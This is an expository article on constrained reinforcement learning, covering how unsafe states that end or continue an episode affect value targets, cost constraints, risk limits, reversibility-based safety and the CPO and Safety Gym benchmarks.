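# Unsafe states that do not end the episode in constrained reinforcement learning

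## Episodes, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behavior by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, which leads to a new situation, or state, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid unsafe states, which are states the designer wants it to stay out of, such as a collision or a pressure too high for a vessel to bear.

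An unsafe state ends the episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, in some tasks but not in others. In Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a standard simulated test, a two-legged robot earns reward for walking forward. By default, the episode ends as soon as the robot's torso drops below a height of 0.8 meters or tilts by more than one radian, so a robot that has fallen earns no more reward. In *Goal*, a task from the Safety-Gymnasium library of safety benchmarks, a robot (a small car, in one version) drives to a series of targets across a floor with eight hazard zones. The zones are circles with no physical substance, so the car can drive through them. Doing so produces a cost, but the episode always continues to its limit of 1,000 steps.

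An unsafe state that ends the episode is called a failure state. The designer often decides whether an unsafe state ends the episode. Walker2D, for example, has a setting that lets the episode continue after the robot falls. This choice determines what the agent can still gain or lose after a violation, and therefore what it learns to do beforehand.

### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, build it from a few parts. A state s describes the current situation and includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. An action a is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. A policy π is the agent's rule of behavior, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return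 is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the hundredth reward in this sum has a weight of about 0.37. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in s and follows its policy. The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. Many learning algorithms rest on that relation. After each step they nudge their estimate of V(s) toward a target:

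r + γV(s′)

The target contains an estimate, V(s′), and using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. The end of an episode also affects the calculation through V(s′).

### Termination, truncation and absorbing states

Termination ends an episode, and the learner counts no reward or cost after it. Sutton and Barto model it as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward. The value of such a state is zero, so the learning target for a transition into it is just the immediate reward r.

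An episode is truncated when data collection stops for a reason other than the agent's state, typically a time limit, and the agent could have continued. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used software library that reports termination and truncation as separate signals, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. After truncation, the learner still counts the estimated value of what would have followed.

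| What happens at s′ | Target | With r = 1, γ = 0.99, V(s′) = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The episode goes on | r + γV(s′) | 100 |
| The episode terminates | r | 1 |
| A time limit truncates the episode | r + γV(s′) | 100 |

In this example, termination removes 99 points of value, even though the reward function includes no penalty for falling. This hidden penalty depends on the rewards being positive. If the agent instead receives −1 at every step, a common way to make a robot leave a maze quickly, V(s′) could be as low as −100. The target is then −100 for carrying on and −1 for terminating, so the agent would do better to fail at once. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in a task that never ends, but it can change the ranking when episodes terminate.

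The same physical event can be modeled as the end of an episode or as a step in a continuing task. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that balances a pole, where the experimenter stands the pole up again after each fall. One can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of +1 per step until the fall, or treat the whole series as one continuing task, with discounting and a reward of −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise. In both versions, the return is highest when the pole stays up as long as possible, but only the episodic version has an absorbing state.

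Mistaking truncation for termination can give a learner badly wrong value targets. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two states. In state A, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and yields −1 at every step. If the task itself ends at a fixed time, the best plan is to jump at the last moment and collect the 1. If the time limit is only there for convenience in training, B has a value of −100 at γ = 0.99, and the correct target for jumping is 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98. A learner that wrongly treats the cutoff as termination would use a target of 1 for a jump made just before it.

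The same thing happened with a simulated one-legged robot. When Pardo and colleagues gave the agent the remaining time as an input and treated the time limit as the end of the task, it learned to throw itself forward and fall at the finish, which gained distance without penalty. When they kept V(s′) in the target at timeouts, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

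### Costs and the constrained Markov decision process

A designer can express safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The main alternative is a separate signal, called the cost, with its own limit. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) gave the general theory for a controller that minimizes one quantity subject to upper limits on others. His examples were engineering objectives such as delay, loss and throughput. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed the same framework as the standard for safe exploration and built the Safety Gym benchmark around it.

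A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with a cost c added at each step and a budget d. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

In the simplest design, the cost is 1 at each step the agent spends in an unsafe state and 0 at every other step. C(π) is then the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A budget of 10 in the 1,000-step driving task lets the car spend up to 1% of its time in hazard zones, averaged over episodes.

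Researchers still use this definition with little change, though they differ on whether to discount the cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up the raw costs over a fixed number of steps, as Ray and colleagues did. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts them. The two budgets are on different scales. With γ = 0.99, a car that sits in a hazard zone for all 1,000 steps has a raw cost of 1,000 and a discounted cost of about 100. One unsafe step halfway through the episode adds 1 to the raw total but less than 0.01 to the discounted one, so late violations count very little toward a discounted budget.

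The CMDP framework does not specify whether a violation ends the episode. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria*, which deals with routing, counts costs until the process reaches an absorbing set of states. In the driving task, costs accumulate until the time limit. The constraint C(π) ≤ d has the same form in both settings but can restrict quite different things.

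### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a single number and have no built-in way to respect a limit on another. The standard remedy is to combine the two objectives in a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that is zero or positive:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The agent looks for the policy that makes L large, and the algorithm looks for the λ that makes it small. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant, so if reward and cost share the same discounting, the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe λ as the price of a violation. The algorithm adjusts that price as it goes, with a step size α, and never lets it fall below zero:

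λ ← λ + α(C(π) − d)

Suppose the limit is d = 10 unsafe steps per episode, the step size is α = 0.01 and the current Lagrange multiplier is 0.5. The multiplier rises to 0.7 if the latest episodes average 30 unsafe steps and falls to 0.44 if they average 4.

Ray and colleagues point out that a designer using a fixed penalty cannot work out the right value from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a penalty can stop the agent from learning the task. They add that a fixed penalty does not enforce the safety requirement during training, even if the final policy is safe.

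There is also a mathematical reason to use a constraint instead of a fixed penalty. Suppose a car can take a shortcut through a hazard zone, with a return of 100 and 20 unsafe steps, or a detour with a return of 80 and no unsafe steps. If the CMDP allows an average of 10 unsafe steps per episode, the best policy takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, for an average return of 90. A fixed penalty of λ per unsafe step cannot single out this policy. The shortcut scores higher when λ is below 1, and the detour scores higher when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both score 80, so every mixture of the two is equally good, including the policy that always takes the shortcut and has twice the allowed number of unsafe steps.

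Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, makes the general point that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, one that takes the same action every time it is in a given state, while a CMDP may not have one. Even the ideal multiplier therefore does not turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP. The solution must maximize L, and changing λ must not lower L any further. In the example, only the even mixture meets both conditions.

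Szepesvári concedes that randomizing raises questions of accountability in applications such as autonomous driving. But deterministic policies can earn far less reward, and deciding whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently for all large problems). The example also shows that a limit on the average does not limit each trip, since half the trips use 20 unsafe steps and the other half use none, for an average of 10.

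### Occurrence, duration and severity

When an unsafe state ends the episode, an indicator cost can total only 0 or 1. Its undiscounted average is then the probability of failure, so a budget on the average cost limits that probability. If the episode can continue after a violation, a designer may want separate limits on the probability of a violation, how long it lasts and how severe it is.

If the concern is whether an unsafe state occurs at all, the constraint should limit risk, the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. The constraint is risk ≤ ω, where ω is the risk limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint and notes that it is hard to solve directly. One reason is that risk is not a sum over steps. Further unsafe steps after the first do not add to it, so the learner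 has to track whether a violation has already happened. A common substitute is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the risk. A budget of 0.05 unsafe steps therefore guarantees a risk of at most 5%, but a budget of 1 or more guarantees nothing about risk.

The substitute also doesn't distinguish between how often a policy enters an unsafe zone and how long it stays there. One policy might enter a zone in 10% of episodes and leave after a single step, while another enters in 1% of episodes and stays for ten steps. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, although the first is ten times as likely to enter the zone.

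The indicator cost is the natural measure of duration because it counts unsafe steps, but it ignores their order. Ten one-step visits to a hazard zone have the same total cost as one unbroken stay of ten steps (apart from any discounting), because C(π) depends only on how often the agent is in each state. If the harm comes from long exposure, as with heat, the designer needs a per-step cost that grows the longer the agent stays, and the state must then include the time already spent in the zone.

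To reflect severity, a cost must vary with how bad the violation is. The default cost in Safety Gym is 1 anywhere inside a zone. The documentation of its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, gives a cost proportional to the zone's radius minus the car's distance from the center, so the cost is zero at the edge and highest at the center. Suppose a zone has a radius of 0.2 and a cost factor of 1. A car that spends ten steps 0.01 inside the edge accumulates a cost of 0.1, and one that spends two steps at the center accumulates 0.4. With Safety Gym's default cost, the totals would be 10 and 2, so the car that stayed near the edge would have the higher cost.

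Even with a graded cost, a long, mild violation can add up to the same total as a short, severe one. A designer who cares about the worst moment can instead cap the cost at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues list cases where a single excess may do lasting harm, such as too much torque on a robot's joints, too high a dose of radiation or too much pressure in a chemical plant. They observe that one way to write such a cap into a CMDP is to send every violation to an absorbing failure state with a heavy penalty. This treats a moment of excess pressure the same way as the walking robot's fall.

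## 2001 to 2012: failure states that end the process

In reinforcement learning, modeling a violation as the end of the process goes back at least to *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001). Geibel studied processes with "fatal states" and defined risk as the probability of entering one, while most work on risk in the field at that time dealt with how much the return varies or with its worst outcomes. Geibel looked for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk stays below a user-chosen limit ω. This problem is a CMDP in which risk is the constrained quantity.

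Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, proved that risk is an expected total cost and tested their approach on a simulated chemical plant. They called failure states "error states".

Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example is a plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure goes too high. The return is the plant's yield. A designer could subtract a large penalty for an explosion, but Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to weigh an explosion against yield when human lives are at stake. They also pointed out that a penalty leaves the probability of an explosion unknown. With a penalty of 1,000, an agent would accept up to 1 percentage point of extra risk for 10 more units of yield, and up to 5 points for 50 more. The designer has therefore set no limit on the risk, which depends on how much yield the plant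 can produce.

### Risk as a total cost

Let Φ be the set of error states and Γ the set of harmless end states, such as goals. The risk of a policy, starting from state x, is:

ρ(x) = P(the process ever reaches Φ, starting from x)

Learning algorithms estimate expected sums, so Geibel and Wysotzki had to turn this probability into a sum. Their construction has three parts:

1. Add an absorbing state η. Every state in Φ or Γ now leads to η in one step, and the process stays there.
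2. Charge a cost of 1 for the move from a state in Φ to η. Every other move costs 0.
3. Add up the costs without discounting.

A run that reaches an error state moves on to η, pays 1 and never comes back, so its total cost is exactly 1. A run that avoids Φ has a total cost of 0. The total cost C therefore has only two possible values, and its average is the probability of the larger one:

E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = ρ(x)

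The agent incurs the cost when it leaves Φ so that the equation also holds for a run that starts in an error state. Such a run has a risk of 1 but never enters Φ, so a cost on entry would never apply. Since risk is now a sum of costs, the agent can learn it from experience by bootstrapping, just as it learns a value function.

The proof needs termination at the point where it limits each run to one payment. Suppose instead that the unsafe state is a hazard zone, that the episode continues, and that a car pays 1 for every step it spends inside. The total cost is then N, the number of unsafe steps, and its average is:

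E[N] = ρ × (average number of unsafe steps in runs that have at least one)

When every violation ends the episode at once, the second factor is 1 and the equation reduces to Geibel and Wysotzki's result. Otherwise, the sum counts unsafe steps instead of unsafe runs. Suppose a car enters an unsafe zone on 10% of its trips and, once inside, has an 80% chance of staying there at each step. Each visit lasts five steps on average, so even with only one visit on each of those trips, the car's expected cost is 0.5, while its risk is 0.1. To meet a cost budget of 0.1 with visits of that length, it would have to cut its risk to 0.02.

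The identity can hold without termination if the state includes a flag that records whether a violation has already happened. The designer then assigns a cost of 1 when the flag first switches on and 0 afterward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's construction, the move to η ensures that the cost is counted only once. It also cuts off all future reward, but the proof depends only on the single cost.

### Adjusting the weight on reward

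To find a policy that respects the limit, Geibel and Wysotzki combined value and risk with a weight ξ that is zero or positive:

ξV(x) − ρ(x)

The agent keeps separate estimates of return and risk for each action, and picks the action with the best combined score. The algorithm starts with ξ = 0, so the agent first learns to minimize risk, ignoring the reward. That first policy shows whether the limit ω is attainable. The algorithm then raises ξ in small steps, and the agent relearns each time from its previous estimates, until the risk in one of the relevant starting states exceeds ω.

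If return and risk share a discount factor, maximizing this score is the same as maximizing the return with a penalty of 1/ξ for each failure. A weight of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore use a penalty, but their algorithm adjusts it to fit the limit, as with the Lagrange multiplier λ. The search starts cautiously, with an unlimited penalty, and gradually lowers it.

The method is a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the best policy. It considers only deterministic policies, which Geibel and Wysotzki preferred for efficiency and predictability, although the best policy for a CMDP may need to randomize. Learning can also oscillate if the return is discounted and the risk is not. Discounting both prevents this but understates the risk. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen 20 steps ahead counts as a risk of about 0.12. Geibel and Wysotzki suggested using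 the discounted risk for learning and the undiscounted risk for checking whether a policy meets the risk limit.

They first tried the algorithm on a grid of 36 cells, where the 11 cells along the left and bottom edges were error states. One goal was in the opposite corner, and the other was beside the error states. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, all other rewards were 0, and the discount factor was 0.9. The risk limit was 0.13 from every starting cell.

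The policy with the lowest risk kept all 25 other cells within the limit and had an average value of 0.442. From some cells near the edge, it headed for the more distant goal. The policy with the highest value scored 0.46 but broke the limit in two cells. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that kept all 25 cells within the limit. The gap in value is small, so the example is more an illustration of the method than evidence of a large benefit.

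As Geibel and Wysotzki noted, termination adds a hidden penalty here too. One error cell lies directly below the goal near the edges. Termination makes this cell worth 0, but if the episode continued there, a single move up would reach the goal 79% of the time, so the cell would be worth at least 0.79.

### The feed tank

The larger experiment uses a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best when the outflow from the tank stays at 0.8, so the reward at each step is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The inflow is random, and its average falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and then partly recovers over the 16 steps. The tank level starts at 0.4 and should stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout the run with a probability of at least 80% or 90%, which corresponds to a risk limit ω of 0.2 or 0.1.

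The two aims conflict. If the outflow stays at 0.8 and the inflow follows its average exactly, the level peaks at 0.74, so a slightly higher inflow pushes it over the limit. The variability of the return is also a poor measure of risk here, because the return of this constant-outflow policy is always zero, the best possible, however often the tank level leaves its interval.

A tank level of 0.76 violates the constraint but doesn't have to end the process. At the seventh step, when the average inflow is 0.5, an outflow of 0.8 would lower the level to 0.73 by the next step. Geibel and Wysotzki nevertheless ended the run "artificially" at the first violation and gave the error state a value of zero. They reasoned that the constraint concerns only whether any violation occurs. Further violations make no difference, so after the first one the controller could hold the outflow at 0.8 and lose no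 more reward.

This treatment is accurate for the chosen constraint, but it leaves out much of what happens in a real tank. The algorithm has no incentive to learn how to bring the level back into its interval, and a violation that would last one step counts the same as one that would last for the rest of the run. Because rewards in the tank are never positive, only the risk term discourages the agent from ending the run early.

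Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with an earlier analytical method by Li and colleagues, which assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. They trained each type of controller ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

| Controller | Risk limit 0.2 | Risk limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
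| Li and colleagues' fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned controller that observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that observes the level did best at both limits, but it had information that a fixed schedule cannot use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one did better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The clearer advantage of learning is that it works even when the analytical assumptions fail. In a harder version of the problem, the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within set ranges, and their distribution had two peaks. The algorithm still found a range of policies, but the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%, too high for a 5% limit.

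### From listed failures to the ability to return

An agent that estimates risk from experience has to fail sometimes. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues objected that earlier methods, including Geibel's, either assumed known dynamics or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. They wanted an agent that could explore an industrial plant without ever causing damage. They called a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it.

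A supercritical state can look harmless. In the gas turbine simulated by Hans and colleagues, more fuel gives more power but can amplify a damaging vibration, and a reward below −1 is fatal. A turbine that arrives at a fuel setting of 0.9 and a vibration of 6 earns a reward of about 1.9. On the next step the agent can lower, keep or raise the fuel, for rewards of about −1.1, −1.3 and −1.4, all of which are fatal. The agent therefore needs to stay in the feasible set, the states from which some policy can keep satisfying the constraint. This set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the constraint now. Hans and colleagues used a backup policy to return the turbine to familiar, safe states whenever exploration took it to an unknown state.

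*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Its starting point is that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. The assumption fails for a helicopter that has crashed or a skier in a valley without a lift.

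Their definition imagines that someone recalls the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if a return policy exists such that:

P(the agent gets back to its home state after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. The same return policy must serve for every possible version of those surroundings. For example, if the way home is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the agent cannot tell which, it has a 50% chance of picking the correct side, even though a way home certainly exists.

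This definition needs no list of failure states, whereas *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) points out that Geibel and Wysotzki's does. Moldovan and Abbeel also argued that no list of safe states or actions could replace their definition, because safety depends on how often the agent visits those states or takes those actions. If an action has a 1% chance of stranding the agent, the chance of return is 99% after taking it once but only about 37% after taking it 100 times.

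Moldovan and Abbeel also use termination, but only in their calculation. A return policy might pass through the home state several times, so a sum of visits could exceed 1. They therefore let the process end on the first arrival, which makes the sum equal the probability of returning. This applies Geibel and Wysotzki's device to a desirable state.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that can be checked efficiently, by averaging over the possible surroundings and subtracting a correction for uncertainty. Without the correction, repeated attempts to climb a slope would be treated as independent. If the slope had a 50% chance of being climbable, success within ten attempts would seem nearly certain, even though a slope too steep for the first attempt would also be too steep for the other nine.

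They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured success by how much the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
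|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A stricter requirement also greatly reduced exploration, and return could not be guaranteed. These results come from one stretch of terrain, but Moldovan and Abbeel found the same advantage over unconstrained exploration in randomly generated grids. The stranded rover was not strictly in an absorbing state, because it could still drive around inside the crater, but it could no longer reach anything outside.

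### Is reversibility a good definition of safety?

Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a useful rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition, because it "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". For instance, a robot's owner may want it to glue two parts together.

Part of the answer to this objection is that Moldovan and Abbeel's condition does not require the agent to be able to undo each action. A rover may roll down a slope it can't climb, as long as another route leads home. Also, the condition applies during exploration, when the agent knows little about the consequences of its actions and has good reason to keep its options open.

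The gluing robot remains a problem if the home state includes the two loose parts. If a designer defined home by only the robot's own position and condition, gluing would be allowed, but so would breaking a vase.

Moldovan and Abbeel assumed in the 2011 workshop version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the agent can reach its objective and return. They expected this assumption to hold in most interesting real-world problems, but it fails for a probe on a one-way mission. For other applications they suggested different constraints, such as a minimum expected reward for a chemical plant that must stay profitable, or a set of safe states that experienced pilots specify for a helicopter. These all fit the constrained framework that Ray and colleagues recommend, so the disagreement is about which quantity to constrain.

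Another response is to treat reversibility as information for the agent instead of a strict requirement. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, observe that an irreversible step can be good, for example when it permanently removes a danger. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state where the agent took it. They approximate this by training a classifier to predict which of two observations came first. If two events always occur in the same order, the step between them is probably hard to reverse.

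One method from Grinsztajn and colleagues subtracts a penalty for irreversible actions, so the agent still takes them when the reward is large enough. The other blocks them entirely, which Grinsztajn and colleagues recommend where safety comes first. The penalty addresses the objection that some irreversible actions are good, but it brings back the trade-off between reward and safety that Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to avoid. *Learning to Undo* (2025) continues research on the signal by estimating how often an agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps after each action.

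Requiring reversibility can also be too permissive, because it allows harmful actions as long as the agent can return. A car that drives through a hazard zone can still return to its starting point, so its policy can be δ-safe even at δ = 1, however long the car stays in the zone. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can include a separate limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, but the designer then has to specify which states are unsafe, as in Geibel's formulation.

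## 2017 to 2019: costs that accumulate while the episode continues

A cost for every step in a hazard zone limits how long a car stays there, which a requirement to return home does not. The constrained policy optimization (CPO) algorithm in 2017 and the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019 made this the usual approach in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy. In both, an agent that enters an unsafe state incurs a cost and can continue its task.

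### Constrained policy optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues wanted every policy during training to come close to meeting the constraint, not just the final one. They divided states into safe and unsafe and assigned a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state.

In the Circle task, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle, but the safe region is a strip narrower than the circle. For a four-legged robot called the ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the center. There are no walls, so an ant that leaves the strip can keep running and earning reward while its cost rises by 1 per step. The cost budget is 10 for a run of 500 steps.

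Another task, Ant-Gather, includes both kinds of unsafe state. The ant collects apples for reward and should avoid bombs. Picking up a bomb adds a cost of 1 and the episode continues, but falling over gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode.

CPO improves the policy in small steps. To predict the cost of a new policy π′ from data collected with the current policy π, it uses:

C(π′) ≈ C(π) + average of A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

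Here A(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra future cost the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then goes back to following π. The average is over the states that π visits and the actions that π′ would take there. The prediction ignores the fact that π′ will visit somewhat different states, so it is reliable only when the two policies are similar. Each update therefore has four parts:

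1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost, and how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost.
2. Find the change with the highest predicted return that keeps the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy within a set distance of the old one.
3. If no policy within that distance meets the budget, ignore the reward and take the step that reduces the cost.
4. Shorten the step if the sampled data show that it would break a constraint.

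The calculation in part 2 produces a new multiplier at every update. The ordinary Lagrangian method instead adjusts the old multiplier a little at a time, so the multiplier can lag when the agent's behavior changes suddenly.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the cost after an update is at most:

d + √(2D) γε / (1 − γ)²

D is the limit on the distance between the policies, and ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. With Achiam and colleagues' settings of γ = 0.995 and D = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600ε. A discounted indicator cost cannot exceed 200 at this γ, so with a budget of 10 the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.034. In most tasks they added a safety margin by training a network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon (within 20 steps, for the ant). They added this probability to the cost, so the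 cost began to rise before the ant reached the boundary.

In the experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end, but its cost sometimes rose far above it during training, for example when the ant learned to run after about 350 updates. Fixed penalties were hard to set. In the ant's Circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn reward.

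### How often and how long

Constraining an indicator cost limits the expected time in unsafe states, which can rank policies differently from the probability of entering them. For example, policy A, which enters a hazard zone in 10% of episodes and stays for 20 steps, has an expected cost of 2 per episode, while policy B, which enters in every episode and leaves after one step, has an expected cost of 1.

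| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unsafe steps in an episode with a violation | 20 | 1 |
| Expected cost if the episode continues | 2 | 1 |
| Expected cost if the first entry ends the episode | 0.1 | 1 |

Only B meets a cost budget of 1.5, and only A meets a risk limit of 0.2. If the first entry into the unsafe state ends the episode, the ranking by cost reverses, because A's long stays are cut to one step. The budget of 1.5 then has no effect, since no episode can cost more than 1. These figures assume that the policies stay the same, but an agent trained with termination would also change its behavior, because it would receive no reward after a violation.

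As in the discussion of Geibel and Wysotzki's proof, the average number of unsafe steps, E[N], equals the risk ρ times the mean number of unsafe steps in runs with a violation, because the other runs add nothing. The expected cost is therefore 0.1 × 20 = 2 for A and 1 × 1 = 1 for B. The mean in runs with a violation lies between 1 and the episode length, T, so ρ ≤ E[N] ≤ ρT. In a 1,000-step task, an expected cost of 1 could therefore come from a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

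An agent can reduce its expected cost by entering unsafe zones less often or by leaving them sooner. With a multiplier of 0.5, leaving a zone ten steps earlier is worth 5 units of reward.

### Safety Gym

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in November 2019, researchers were using different tasks and different ways of evaluating safety. The benchmark's 18 constrained environments combine three robots (a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three tasks (moving to goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot memorize a safe route.

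In Safety Gym, the robot must avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Pillars block the robot and vases can slide away, but hazard zones don't affect movement. None of these contacts ends the episode, which always runs for 1,000 steps. The combined cost is 1 for any step with at least one unsafe contact, so touching a vase while inside a hazard zone still costs 1.

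Ray and colleagues let the designer choose the budget. In their experiments they set it at 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5% of steps, without discounting. By the inequality above, a policy that uses the whole budget could enter an unsafe state in anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of episodes.

They recommended three measures:

- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode, which should be at most 25
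- the cost rate, meaning all costs during training divided by all training steps

An agent that misses the budget ranks below every agent that meets it, regardless of return. The cost rate covers the whole of training, because an agent may cause a lot of harm before it learns a safe policy. A rate of 0.025 matches the budget, but over the 10 million steps used to train the point and car robots, it still amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps.

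*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey, lists Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Researchers later used Safety Gym to test ending the episode at the first violation instead of letting it continue.

### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms whose original forms ignore costs. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to plain PPO. Excess cost is the amount by which the average cost per episode exceeds 25.

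| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed less than half of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but lost most of the return. The trade-off was worst for the Doggo robot, which has to learn to walk as well as avoid hazards. PPO-Lagrangian's return was essentially zero, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was about 5% of PPO's. CPO's return was 55% of PPO's, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

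This contradicted the 2017 result, although Achiam was an author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They had also left out the network that predicts violations, but that probably explains only part of the difference, because CPO had nearly met its constraints without it in 2017.

Results also depend on the implementation. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, compared three implementations of CPO with the same cost limit of 25. In the point robot's Goal task, their own version's cost was 1.10 times the limit, compared with 1.99 for OpenAI's original code and 2.05 for a third library. In the car's Button task, the figures were 1.75, 3.65 and 3.30, in the same order. CPO exceeded the limit every time, but the differences between implementations were as large as many differences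 between algorithms.

Ji and colleagues' broader results are also less favorable to Lagrangian methods than the 2019 results. Of the 20 navigation tasks for which they list final costs, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit in 14, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each met it in 8. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost also swung further above and below the limit than CPO's did.

These swings come from the way the multiplier changes. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so the multiplier may be far too high by the time the cost has fallen. The agent then becomes overcautious until the multiplier comes down again. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led to a modified Lagrangian method that uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering. The controller reacts to the current excess and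 its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. Ji and colleagues found that a PID version spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, though it finished within the limit in only 9 of the 20 tasks.

### What later benchmarks kept and changed

Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's robots, hazard zones and separate cost signal, and its published comparisons use the same budget of 25. It added more robots, camera input and tasks for several agents. It also expanded unsafe states to include more than hazardous places and collisions. In its velocity tasks, a robot gets more reward for running faster but incurs a cost for going too fast. In a task with robotic hands, one finger joint can bend 20 degrees to either side, and each time step it spends beyond 10 degrees incurs a cost of 1. The hand still works at 15 degrees, so there is no natural reason to end the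 episode there.

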